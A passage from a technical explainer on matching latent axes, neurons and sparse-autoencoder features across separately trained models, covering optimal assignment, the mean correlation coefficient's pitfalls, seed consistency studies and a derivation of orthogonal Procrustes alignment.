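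In the four-input example, sorting by variance works for members A and B. A's axes have variances of 2 and 0.5 and B's have 0.5 and 2, so sorting swaps B's axes and pairs each with its counterpart in A. One pair still has opposite signs, because flipping an axis doesn't change its variance. Sorting fails for member C because both its axes have a variance of 1.25.

Such ties also occur in trained networks. Do and Tran trained an adversarial autoencoder with ten latent coordinates on dSprites, a collection of simple shapes that vary in five ways. Five axes had equally high informativeness and the other five scored almost zero. Sorting by informativeness separates the useful axes from the rest, but leaves 120 possible orders among the useful ones. An adversarial autoencoder makes the coordinates follow the prior across the whole dataset without penalising the information they carry about each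 input. The scores were more uneven in the VAEs that Do and Tran tested, whose loss does penalise this information.

Sorting axes by a score is unreliable when the scores are close, even if they aren't equal. Suppose two axes have average variances of 1.00 and 0.95, and each variance varies across ensemble members with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their difference has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the variation is normal and independent, the order reverses in about 24 per cent of members and differs between members in about 36 per cent of pairs. The ensemble's "first" axis would then mix two quantities, even though every member had learned both.

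Scores are more reliable for deciding which axes to leave out. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) found in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* that uninformative VAE axes typically have a KL divergence far below 0.01 and informative ones far above it, so the exact threshold matters little.

### Matching by similarity

Matching compares the axes' values directly. Both models receive the same inputs, and the procedure has four steps:

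1. Compute the correlation between every axis of one model and every axis of the other, which gives a d × d matrix.
2. Take absolute values, because an axis and its mirror image carry the same information.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. This is the optimal assignment, which the Hungarian algorithm finds without trying all d! pairings.
4. Return to the original correlations and flip one axis in each matched pair whose correlation is negative.

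For A and B, the matrix of absolute correlations has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, so the four steps recover the signed permutation that relates the two models. In other cases, matched axes may still need rescaling, because correlation does not depend on scale or offset.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a common measure of agreement, is the average of the matched absolute correlations. *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) uses it to compare a learned representation with a known one. When the true factors are unknown, *ICE-BeeM* (2020) applies it to pairs of models trained from different random starts. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) applies optimal assignment to sparse autoencoders, networks that represent another model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary.

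Greedy matching is a simpler alternative to step 3. It pairs the two axes with the largest correlation in the matrix, removes their row and column, and repeats. In the following example, the rows are one model's axes and the columns are the other's.

| | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis a | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Axis b | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Axis c | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Greedy matching pairs c with 3 and a with 1, which leaves b with 2 at a correlation of only 0.20. The total is 1.65. Optimal assignment keeps c with 3 but pairs a with 2 and b with 1, for a total of 2.00. Neither answer is clearly right, because axis a resembles axes 1 and 2 almost equally. This suggests that the second model has mixed the first model's axes, and no one-to-one pairing can represent a mixture.

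Both methods can also pair axes that have no counterpart. If two models have ten coordinates each but only six informative ones, a full assignment still pairs the four uninformative axes in each. Lang and colleagues therefore split each run's axes into two groups by KL divergence and match only the more informative group. They take the run with the most informative axes as the reference and compare axes by how strongly they affect each output variable. Their greedy matching stops when the best remaining correlation falls below a threshold. The procedure then fills the leftover positions at random, so an average over runs is meaningful only for the positions filled by matching. They note that the Hungarian algorithm could replace the greedy step, but not the screening or the threshold.

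With too few inputs, noise can produce strong matches. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) shows that if one representation is random, the expected MCC grows roughly as √(2 ln m / n), where m is its number of coordinates and n is the number of inputs. This happens because the assignment selects the largest of many chance correlations. In one test with half as many coordinates as inputs, noise scored 0.83. The researchers consider the MCC unreliable once m exceeds about a tenth of n.

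### Matching cannot undo a rotation

C's latent space is A's turned by 45 degrees, which gives these correlations between their axes:

| | C's first axis | C's second axis |
|---|---|---|
| A's first axis | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| A's second axis | −0.447 | 0.447 |

C's two axes resemble A's first axis equally, and both resemble it more than they resemble A's second. The two pairings therefore tie, with a mean absolute correlation of 0.67. After either pairing, with the signs corrected, the squared distances between corresponding points in A and C add up to 5.86. The squared lengths of A's points add up to only 10, so most of the mismatch that matters for averaging remains. Rotating C back by 45 degrees would remove the mismatch.

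Two models can have a low matched correlation even if they have learned the same things, and a high one even if they don't share axes, especially when there are few axes. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance are rotated by a random angle θ, matching pairs each old axis with the nearer new one, so the matched correlation is the larger of |cos θ| and |sin θ|. This is always at least about 0.71 and averages 0.90 over all angles.

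*One latent to fit them all* (2025) uses a VAE with two latent coordinates to describe how gas and stars alter the distribution of matter in cosmological simulations. The model was retrained ten times, and every reordering and sign change of the axes was tried for each pair of models. All pairs had a matched correlation above 0.6, with a mean of 0.84, which the paper presents as evidence of a robust latent space. The result suggests that the models hold much of the same information, but it is weak evidence that the individual axes recur, because randomly rotated copies of one latent space could score as highly.

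Correlations between the coordinates can raise the score further, because when several factors rise and fall together, almost any mixture of them resembles each one. Joshi and colleagues prove that as the true factors become perfectly correlated, the MCC approaches 1 even for a representation that mixes all of them. In their simulations, such a representation scored as high as 0.97.

Two axes can match almost perfectly in value and still have different effects when decoded. Suppose one model's coordinates are (u, v) and another's are (u, u + v). Their first coordinates are identical for every input, but increasing the first coordinate while holding the second fixed leaves v unchanged in the first model and lowers it in the second. *From Core to Detail* (2026) found this pattern in two kinds of image model. About six leading axes had squared correlations of at least 0.95 between seeds on 10,000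 held-out images. But when the paper measured whether moving along matched axes changed the images in the same direction, agreement for the six best matches ranged from 0.54 to 0.87 in one kind of model and from 0.70 to 0.89 in the other. A label based on how images change along an axis may therefore not transfer, even if the coordinate's values do.

### Fifty models of the tropical Pacific

Wisinski, Molina and colleagues (2026) tested how well matching works on a large scientific ensemble in *Exploring coupled tropical Pacific variability within a Multi-branch β-Variational Autoencoder*. Their data were monthly maps from a 500-year climate simulation, showing sea surface temperature, the heat stored in the upper 700 metres of the ocean, and outgoing longwave radiation, which indicates deep storm clouds. Each model was a β-VAE (a VAE whose prior term has an adjustable weight β) that compressed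 a month's three maps to 20 latent coordinates. They used 4,800 months for training and 1,200 for testing.

The 50 members, trained with different seeds, all reconstructed the test months almost equally well. For sea surface temperature, the root-mean-square error averaged 0.398, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across members. For all three variables, the standard deviation was about 1 per cent of the mean or less.

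The latent axes were much less consistent. Wisinski and colleagues had already given physical interpretations to the axes of a separate model, which they used as the reference. They computed the 20 × 20 matrix of absolute correlations between this model's axes and each member's on the test months, and found the optimal assignment. The matched correlations averaged about 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 means one axis linearly accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance. Reference axes 1 and 17 matched best, with averages of 0.65 and 0.64 over the 50 members, and axes 4 and 7 matched worst, at 0.44.

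These figures are well above the 0.07 or so expected from noise for 20 coordinates and 1,200 independent inputs, by the formula of Joshi and colleagues. They are much closer to the mean matched correlation of roughly 0.4 that would result if two members had the same 20 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variances, but one was a random rotation of the other. Wisinski and colleagues allowed only for reordering and sign changes, so their results don't show whether the members learned different information or the same information on differently oriented axes.

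Some of their design choices may have made rotations more likely. They set β to 0.0005 because higher values concentrated the information in fewer coordinates, and they chose 20 coordinates partly because this spread the variance evenly. Both choices help the model use its whole latent space, but a small β weakens the part of the loss that distinguishes one orientation from another. Sorting the axes by variance would also have worked badly. Each axis of the reference model held between 3 and 9 per cent of the variance, so the average gap between axes of neighbouring rank was at most about 0.3 percentage points.

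Wisinski and colleagues suggest that axes 1 and 17 match best because they represent El Niño, the dominant climate pattern in the region. After smoothing, the two axes have correlations of 0.82 and −0.81 with a standard El Niño index. The smoothed axes must therefore correlate with each other with a magnitude of at least 0.33, so an El Niño axis in another member could resemble both. The matches are good evidence that the ensemble consistently learns El Niño, but weaker evidence that it consistently divides the pattern between the same two axes.

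The researchers also measured how much each axis contributes to the reconstructed maps. In one experiment they replaced a single coordinate with its mean or with zero and measured how much the maps changed. In another they let one coordinate vary and held the other 19 fixed. They warn that averaging the results over matched axes may combine axes that are not equivalent and so understate the contributions. For example, an axis might contribute 13 per cent in every member, but the matching might find it in only half of them and select axes that contribute 3 per cent in the others. The average would then be 8 per cent, even though no member has an axis with that contribution.

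Wisinski and colleagues therefore put the matched averages in a supplement and reported each member's largest contribution, whatever its index. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the 50 members, as a percentage of the variance in the full reconstruction.

| Variable | Loss when the coordinate is replaced | Variance when only it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Sea surface temperature | 12.6 ± 6.8 | 18.1 ± 9.8 |
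| Ocean heat content | 13.0 ± 4.8 | 16.7 ± 6.5 |
| Outgoing longwave radiation | 14.9 ± 3.8 | 19.4 ± 5.3 |

In one member, replacing a single coordinate removed 40.7 per cent of the variance in sea surface temperature. The seed therefore considerably affects how much a model relies on one axis, even though it hardly affects the reconstruction error.

The largest contribution can be compared across members without matching their axes, because it doesn't change when axes are reordered or their signs are flipped. It can change when the axes are rotated. In the four-input example, with decoders that preserve distances, replacing A's first coordinate with its mean removes 80 per cent of the variance, while replacing either of C's coordinates removes 50 per cent. A and C compute the same function, so the spread in the table may partly reflect how each member's axes are oriented. The axis with the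 largest contribution may also represent different patterns in different members, which this statistic doesn't measure.

### Using agreement between seeds to choose a model

If the match between seeds is poor, one option is to look for training settings that improve it. Duan and colleagues propose unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR) for this, which needs no labels for the true factors. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) explains that UDR assumes models that separate the factors resemble each other up to order and sign, while models that mix the factors do so in different ways.

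The first assumption draws on Rolínek and colleagues' analysis of VAEs. Training tends to make the columns of the derivative matrix orthogonal, where each column describes how the output changes as one latent coordinate changes. This favours particular axes. However, if two columns have the same length, any rotation of the pair keeps them orthogonal, so axes with equal effects remain ambiguous. The second assumption rests mainly on experiments, because there is little theory about how networks mix factors.

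To apply UDR, a researcher trains several seeds at each setting and compares each model with others at the same setting. Let R(a, b) be the absolute similarity between axis a of one model and axis b of the other. The score for the pair is

[Σ_b max_a R(a, b)² / Σ_a R(a, b) + Σ_a max_b R(a, b)² / Σ_b R(a, b)] / (d₁ + d₂).

Here d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of informative axes, those with a KL divergence above 0.01, and the outer sums include only these axes. Each term multiplies an axis's highest similarity by that similarity's share of the axis's total. An axis scores 1 if it matches one counterpart perfectly and has no similarity to any other. A model's final score is the median over its comparisons.

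With ordinary correlations as the similarities, A and B score 1, while A and C score 0.47. Duan and colleagues measured similarity with either rank correlations or the weights of a sparse regression that predicts each axis of one model from all the axes of the other. The regression worked slightly better.

They tested UDR on 5,400 of the VAEs that Locatello and colleagues had trained, covering three image datasets. Two of the datasets had fully known factors, so UDR could be compared with four label-based scores. The rank correlation between UDR and these scores averaged 0.54, or 0.60 when UDR also compared models with different settings. The label-based scores correlated only slightly better with each other, at 0.67. In a test on one method and dataset, UDR's correlation with a label-based score rose from 0.51 with five comparisons per model to 0.61 with 45.

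*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses a simpler version of the method to choose settings for autoencoders trained on a language model's activations. For each setting, it computes the MCC for every pair of seeds and takes the median.

For an ensemble, a high UDR score supports matching the axes without a rotation, because UDR directly measures whether they agree up to order and sign. The axes may still not be the true factors, since models trained from different seeds can agree on the wrong ones. UDR can also give a good model a low score if the other models trained with the same hyperparameters are poor, because none of them resemble it. It often favours models that have learned only some of the factors, because current methods tend to separate factors more cleanly when they keep fewer of them. Duan and colleagues therefore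 suggest choosing the best-scoring model for a given number of informative axes.

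## Do individual neurons and sparse features recur from one network to the next?

The axes of a hidden layer are more likely to be meaningful than those of most latent spaces, because a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. Rotating the inputs to a ReLU and then reversing the rotation on its outputs generally changes the result. A short argument shows which changes of axes can be reversed this way without changing it.

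Suppose that applying an invertible matrix G before the ReLU has the same effect as applying some matrix H after it, so that ReLU(Gz) = H ReLU(z) for every z. Coordinate i on the left is max(0, gᵢ·z), where gᵢ is row i of G, which has a kink wherever gᵢ·z = 0. The right side has kinks only where one of the original coordinates is zero, so gᵢ·z must be a multiple of a single coordinate zⱼ. The multiple must be positive, because the right side stays constant as zⱼ falls below zero. Since G is invertible, each row must use a different coordinate, so G can only reorder the coordinates and rescale them by positive factors.

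This makes the axes special within one network, but it doesn't guarantee that another network will learn the same ones. For inputs between −1 and 1, a network can output x with one hidden unit, as max(0, x + 1) − 1, or with two, as max(0, x) − max(0, −x). None of these three units is a rescaled copy of another. Only experiments can show whether training tends to produce the same units.

### Matching units by their activity

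In 2015 Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues correlated the activity of single units in two networks to find counterparts. They matched units one-to-one, by optimal assignment, and also many-to-one, pairing each unit with its most similar counterpart even if that counterpart was already matched to another unit. According to Karl Li's summary in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), some units had a single partner in the other network, while the networks shared others only as parts of larger subspaces.

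Many-to-one matching also works for layers of different widths, but it favours wide layers. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives an example with two networks, X and Y, of three units each. A third network, Z, has six units and contains a perfect match for every unit in X and Y. Many-to-one matching gives Z a similarity of 1 to both X and Y, even though the similarity of X to Y is 0.

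Their alternative, soft matching, lets a unit divide its match among several counterparts but limits how much each counterpart can receive. Let xᵢ be the activity of unit i of the first network over the paired inputs, centred and scaled to length 1, and let yⱼ be the same for unit j of the second. Then xᵢ·yⱼ is their correlation, and the similarity is

s(X, Y) = max_P Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ (xᵢ·yⱼ).

P is a table of non-negative weights. If the layers have N_x and N_y units, each row of P must sum to 1/N_x and each column to 1/N_y. Finding the best P is a problem in optimal transport, the theory of moving goods from suppliers to receivers at the lowest cost. The same P also minimises the sum Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖², and the square root of that minimum is the soft matching distance. For layers of equal width, the solution is a one-to-one matching and s is the mean correlation between matched units.

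The following example compares a network with two units to one with three. Each cell gives the correlation, followed by the weight in the best P.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit a | 0.9 (1/3) | 0.8 (1/6) | 0.1 (0) |
| Unit b | 0.1 (0) | 0.4 (1/6) | 0.9 (1/3) |

The score is 0.9/3 + 0.8/6 + 0.4/6 + 0.9/3 = 0.80, whichever network comes first. Many-to-one matching would give 0.90 in one direction and 0.87 in the other. In the example with X, Y and Z, soft matching gives Z a similarity of 0.5 to each of the smaller networks, because half of Z's units have no counterpart in that network.

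Khosla and Williams used this score to test whether trained networks share individual axes or only a space. They compared two image classifiers while gradually rotating the activations of one, from no rotation to a full random rotation. The similarity fell steadily as the rotation grew, in both early and late layers, whereas arbitrary axes would have led to no change on average. This held for two seeds of one architecture, two different architectures, and networks trained on different image collections.

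Unit axes therefore recur more than expected by chance, but when Nelson and colleagues aligned two ResNet-18 runs, they found that reordering the units was not enough.

### Matching units by their weights

Researchers can match units by comparing weights, without running any inputs through the networks. Two units are likely counterparts if they have similar incoming and outgoing weights. *Equivariant Deep Weight Space Alignment* (Navon, Shamsian et al., 2024) defines the task as finding one permutation per hidden layer to minimize the total squared distance between the two networks' weights.

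With a single hidden layer, finding the best order for the neurons is one optimal assignment problem. With several, reordering the neurons changes the weights between hidden layers m − 1 and m to PₘWₘPₘ₋₁ᵀ, so the best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

*Git Re-Basin*, which Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues published in 2022, introduced three approximate methods. Activation matching compares the units' responses to a set of inputs. Weight matching improves the permutation of one layer at a time while holding the others fixed. Straight-through estimation searches for permutations that give the merged network a low loss.

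The aim was to merge networks by averaging their weights. A common test measures how far the loss rises along a straight line from one network's weights to the other's, a rise called the barrier. In Navon and colleagues' experiments, weight matching lowered the barrier from 1.12 to 0.66 for small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, but raised it from 1.27 to 1.56 for VGG11, a larger architecture. Units with similar weights are therefore not always interchangeable.

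Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, used weight matching to follow a changing stream of data. He divided several years of Reddit posts and Yelp reviews into windows of 60 or 90 days and trained ten classifiers with different seeds on each window. Every classifier had one hidden layer, with 1,024 units for Reddit and 256 for Yelp. The alignment of the ten seeds within a window works as follows:

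1. Give each hidden unit a signature, which is a list of its incoming weights followed by its outgoing weights. For Reddit this has 2,816 + 6 = 2,822 entries, and for Yelp 768 + 5 = 773.
2. Average the signatures at each index over the ten seeds to obtain a centroid, an artificial reference network.
3. For each seed, use the Hungarian algorithm to find the order of units with the smallest total squared distance between their signatures and the centroid's.
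4. Recompute the centroid from the reordered networks, and repeat step 3 until the orders stop changing.
5. Apply each seed's final order to the rows of its incoming weight matrix, its hidden biases and the columns of its outgoing weight matrix. The output biases stay as they are, because they belong to classes and not to hidden units.

Before alignment, the classifiers clustered by seed in a plot of their weights. Afterwards they clustered by window, and the windows traced a path through time. Part of this change follows from the method, since step 3 pulls the ten networks of a window towards one centroid whether or not their units correspond. The method also has no separate step to match the centroid of one window with that of the next.

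Guan acknowledges that the procedure does not correct for the rescaling of ReLU units. Suppose one unit has incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight 1. A unit with incoming weights (3, 0) and outgoing weight 1/3 makes the same contribution to the output, but the squared distance between their signatures is 4.44. A unit with incoming weights (0, 1) and outgoing weight 1 responds to a different input, but its squared distance from the first is only 2, so the procedure would choose it as the match. Dividing each unit's incoming weights and bias by the length of its incoming weight vector, and multiplying its outgoing weights by that length, would avoid this error.

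### If each neuron has one main job

Matching single neurons is most useful if each neuron represents something definite. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce. This result challenges the long-held view that neurons in language models usually mix unrelated concepts.

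In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

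Neither finding comes from comparing separately trained networks. A neuron could have a single clear function in one network while three neurons share that function in another, so the findings make unit matching more promising but don't show that it works.

Cammarata's separate treatment of signs suggests a change to the method. If a neuron has one function when its activity is positive and another when it is negative, a second network might split those functions between two neurons. Correlating whole neurons would then find only partial matches. Splitting each neuron's activity a into max(0, a) and max(0, −a) before matching would allow each half to match a different neuron.

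None of this applies to the residual stream, where no nonlinear function acts on the coordinates one at a time. To find meaningful axes there, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder.

### How researchers match sparse features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes its feature values z from an activation vector h, and its reconstruction ĥ from z:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

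Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it responds, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. A standard SAE uses a ReLU for σ and a penalty on the sum of the feature values. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The order of the features is arbitrary, as it is for hidden units, but training normally fixes each decoder vector's length at 1, which prevents the features from being rescaled freely.

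To study the effect of the random seed, researchers train two SAEs with different seeds on the same layer of the same frozen model. The decoder vectors of both SAEs lie in the same activation space, so their cosine similarities are meaningful without alignment. For SAEs trained on different models, researchers would have to align the activation spaces first or compare feature values on paired inputs instead. High cosine similarities are very unlikely to arise by chance. In 768 dimensions, the formula of Joshi and colleagues implies that the best match among 16,384 random directions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.16 with a given direction.

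Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran the optimal assignment separately on encoder and decoder vectors. They called a feature shared if both assignments gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Only 30 per cent of features met this test in an SAE with 131,000 features trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42 per cent in an SAE with 32,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Both Pythia SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

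The number of unmatched features fell slowly as more seeds were added. With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Many unmatched features still had clear interpretations, so a clear interpretation does not show that a feature will recur. For example, one unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner, with a cosine of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words.

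### Why the reported consistency ranges so widely

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that suitable designs can achieve much higher consistency. They report a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, also trained on Pythia-160M. They compute the MCC from cosines between decoder vectors instead of correlations between coordinates.

Song and colleagues' 0.80 is an average cosine, whereas Paulo and Belrose's 30 per cent is the share of features above a threshold. The mean could be 0.80 even if only a third of the pairs reached 0.7, provided those pairs matched perfectly and the rest fell just short. By Song and colleagues' counts, 83 per cent of 16,383 matched pairs had a cosine above about 0.58. Together with the mean, this implies that at least about 45 per cent exceeded 0.7. This lower bound is slightly above the 42 per cent that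 Paulo and Belrose found for the same model under a stricter rule and with twice as many features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as present in another SAE if any of that SAE's decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own decoder vector.

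| Study | Model and number of features | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,000 | The same | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Any decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% on average |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | Mean decoder cosine after matching | 0.80 |

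The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states that often fewer than half of features stay the same across seeds. A general statement like this means little without the matching rule and the dictionary size.

The number of features also affects overlap. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, and simulations by Song and colleagues suggest one reason. When the data contained 80 true features and each SAE had room for 160, the SAEs matched the true features with a mean cosine of 0.95 but each other with only 0.77. The surplus features gave each seed several acceptable ways to represent the same thing. Too little room also caused disagreement. With 800 true features and room for 80, the SAEs matched the true features at 0.75 and each other at 0.60.

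Rare features recur less than common ones. In Song and colleagues' Pythia SAEs, the mean cosine similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest group of features to 0.96 for the most frequent.

Studies disagree about which SAE architecture learns the most consistent features. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs the most consistent and standard ReLU SAEs less so, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. Gerasimov and colleagues also found standard SAEs more consistent than TopK SAEs. In their tests, 81 per cent of a standard SAE's features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other seeds, compared with 52 per cent for a TopK SAE with about the same number of active features. However, the standard SAE explained less of the variance in the activations (83 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the TopK SAE).

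Song and colleagues chose each architecture's settings to maximise consistency, which may explain part of the disagreement. Their standard SAE also had many features that almost never activated, and these lowered its average.

Longer training makes features more likely to recur across seeds, up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent of other seeds. The share of unstable features fell early in training, then levelled off near 8 per cent at 10 billion tokens.

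Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million. The SAE trained on 5 million tokens already had reconstruction quality close to that of the 500-million-token SAE. As with the softmax models of Nielsen and colleagues, good performance did not guarantee similar representations.

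### Does a matched feature have the same effect?

Two features can point in the same direction but respond to different inputs. Li tested matched features by their effects in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. He subtracted one feature's contribution from a layer, recorded how the model's output changed, and did the same with the feature's match from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

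Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed across three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or when the second SAE had random decoder directions. The SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images (about a million tokens at most), so more data might raise the pass rates.

Li also derived a cheaper check that compares what the two features add at the layer itself. The relative squared error there is

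1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine of the decoder vectors, ρ is the cosine of the two features' values over all tokens, and r is the ratio of the sizes of those values. Even with the best possible r, the error is 1 − (cρ)², so it can be 0.25 or less only if cρ is at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 fails however closely its activity agrees. The check predicted the result of the full test wrongly for at most 1.3 per cent of the pairs in any setting. The usual threshold of 0.7 is therefore too low for anyone who wants to replace one seed's feature with another's.

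### What happens to the features that don't recur

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. In automatically generated explanations, unstable features were described more often than stable ones as responding to surface details, such as fragments of words.

However, the main directions spanned by one seed's unstable features also accounted for much of the variation among another seed's, so their directions were not random. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs trained from different seeds often cover the same region of activation space but use different axes within it. They reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a shared plane. SAEs from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature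 from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the shared region has many more dimensions than a plane. By a measure of effective dimension, the unstable features occupied about 60 per cent of the activation space, compared with 80 per cent for the stable ones. Two regions that large would overlap considerably by chance, so the overlap alone is modest evidence for the explanation. Where the explanation holds, no one-to-one matching of features can recover the correspondence, because the features from different seeds differ by a rotation within the region.

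## How does Procrustes analysis bring two latent spaces into one frame?

If two members differ by a rotation, no reordering will match their axes, but paired inputs make it easy to find the rotation itself. Let X and Y be the representation matrices of two members with d latent coordinates each, computed on the same n inputs in the same order. Subtract each column's mean, so that both clouds of points are centred on the origin. Orthogonal Procrustes analysis finds the d × d matrix R that minimises

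‖XR − Y‖², subject to RᵀR = I.

The squared norm sums all squared entries, which here gives the total squared distance between corresponding points. The condition RᵀR = I restricts R to orthogonal maps. R transforms the source X, and the target Y stays fixed.

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis aligns two latent spaces with an orthogonal map, which preserves the distances and angles between inputs. For this reason, *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) allows only orthogonal maps when it compares networks.

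The method comes from psychology, where researchers describe many test scores by a few underlying factors whose axes are free to rotate. Green published a solution in 1952 that required both matrices to have linearly independent columns. Schönemann (1966) removed that restriction in *A Generalized Solution of the Orthogonal Procrustes Problem*.

### Deriving the best map

Schönemann used calculus with Lagrange multipliers. A shorter derivation, close to one in *A Purely Algebraic Justification of the Kabsch-Umeyama Algorithm* (Lawrence, Bernal and Witzgall, 2019), needs only the trace, which is the sum of a square matrix's diagonal entries. It uses the identities ‖A‖² = tr(AᵀA) and tr(AB) = tr(BA).

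Expanding the squared norm gives

‖XR − Y‖² = tr(RᵀXᵀXR) − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY) + tr(YᵀY).

The first term equals tr(XᵀXRRᵀ), which is ‖X‖² because RRᵀ = I, and the last term is ‖Y‖². Neither depends on R, so the best R maximises tr(RᵀM), where M = XᵀY. Entry (i, j) of M is n times the covariance between coordinate i of the source and coordinate j of the target.

Now take the singular value decomposition of M,

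M = USVᵀ,

where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal, with entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d ≥ 0 called singular values. Then

tr(RᵀM) = tr(RᵀUSVᵀ) = tr(VᵀRᵀU S) = Σᵢ Qᵢᵢσᵢ, with Q = VᵀRᵀU.

Q is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when every Qᵢᵢ is 1, which makes Q the identity matrix. Solving VᵀRᵀU = I for R gives

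R = UVᵀ.

The columns of U are directions in the source's latent space, and the columns of V are their partners in the target's. R turns each source direction onto its partner. The remaining squared error, which Weisstein, in *Orthogonal Procrustes Problem*, also gives, is

‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(σ₁ + … + σ_d).

The calculation takes on the order of nd² + d³ steps, so even a layer with several hundred coordinates is easy to align.

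### Aligning member C with member A

In the four-input example, C's latent space is A's rotated 45 degrees anticlockwise. With C as the source X and A as the target Y,

| M = XᵀY | A's first axis | A's second axis |
|---|---|---|
| C's first axis | 5.66 | −1.41 |
| C's second axis | 5.66 | 1.41 |

The columns of this matrix are perpendicular and have lengths 8 and 2, so these are the singular values. Dividing each column by its length gives U, and V is the identity matrix, so R has rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). R turns each point 45 degrees clockwise, which moves C's first point from (1.41, 1.41) to (2, 0), the position of the same point in A. Each cloud has a squared norm of 10, so the remaining error is 10 + 10 − 2(8 + 2) = 0, compared with 5.86 for the best signed permutation.

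Software and textbooks differ on whether points are the rows or the columns of a matrix. Weisstein uses columns, so the map multiplies from the left. Mixing the two conventions replaces R with its transpose, which rotates the points in the wrong direction. C would then land on B, with a squared error of 20 from A.

Suppose C places input 1 at (1.41, 2.41) instead of (1.41, 1.41), and nothing else changes. The cloud's mean moves to (0, 0.25), and its squared norm after centring is 13.58. The singular values of M become 9.52 and 1.98, so the remaining error is 13.58 + 10 − 2(9.52 + 1.98) = 0.58. The best turn is now 52 degrees.

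| Input | Position in A | Position in C after alignment | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (2.58, 0.22) | 0.62 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−0.07, 0.84) | 0.18 |
| 3 | (−2, 0) | (−2.18, 0.09) | 0.20 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (−0.32, −1.15) | 0.35 |

Only input 1 moved, but all four points now miss their targets. The original 45-degree turn without re-centring would leave a squared error of 1, all of it at input 1. Squaring weights large errors more heavily, so the least-squares fit shifts and turns the whole cloud, spreading the error across the points to reduce the total. A mismatch at one input after alignment may therefore come from a difference between the models at another input.

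### Shifts, scale and weights

Centring is the best correction for a shift. Lawrence and colleagues prove that if a map leaves the two means a distance δ apart, making the means coincide reduces the squared error by exactly nδ². In the example above, the reduction is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Without centring, a large offset from the origin can dominate M, so that R lines up the offsets instead of the shapes of the clouds.

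Two members may also use different overall scales. Crosilla, in *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences*, credits Schönemann and Carroll (1970) with adding a scale factor c, which changes the quantity to minimise to ‖cXR − Y‖². The best R stays the same, and

c = (σ₁ + … + σ_d) / ‖X‖².

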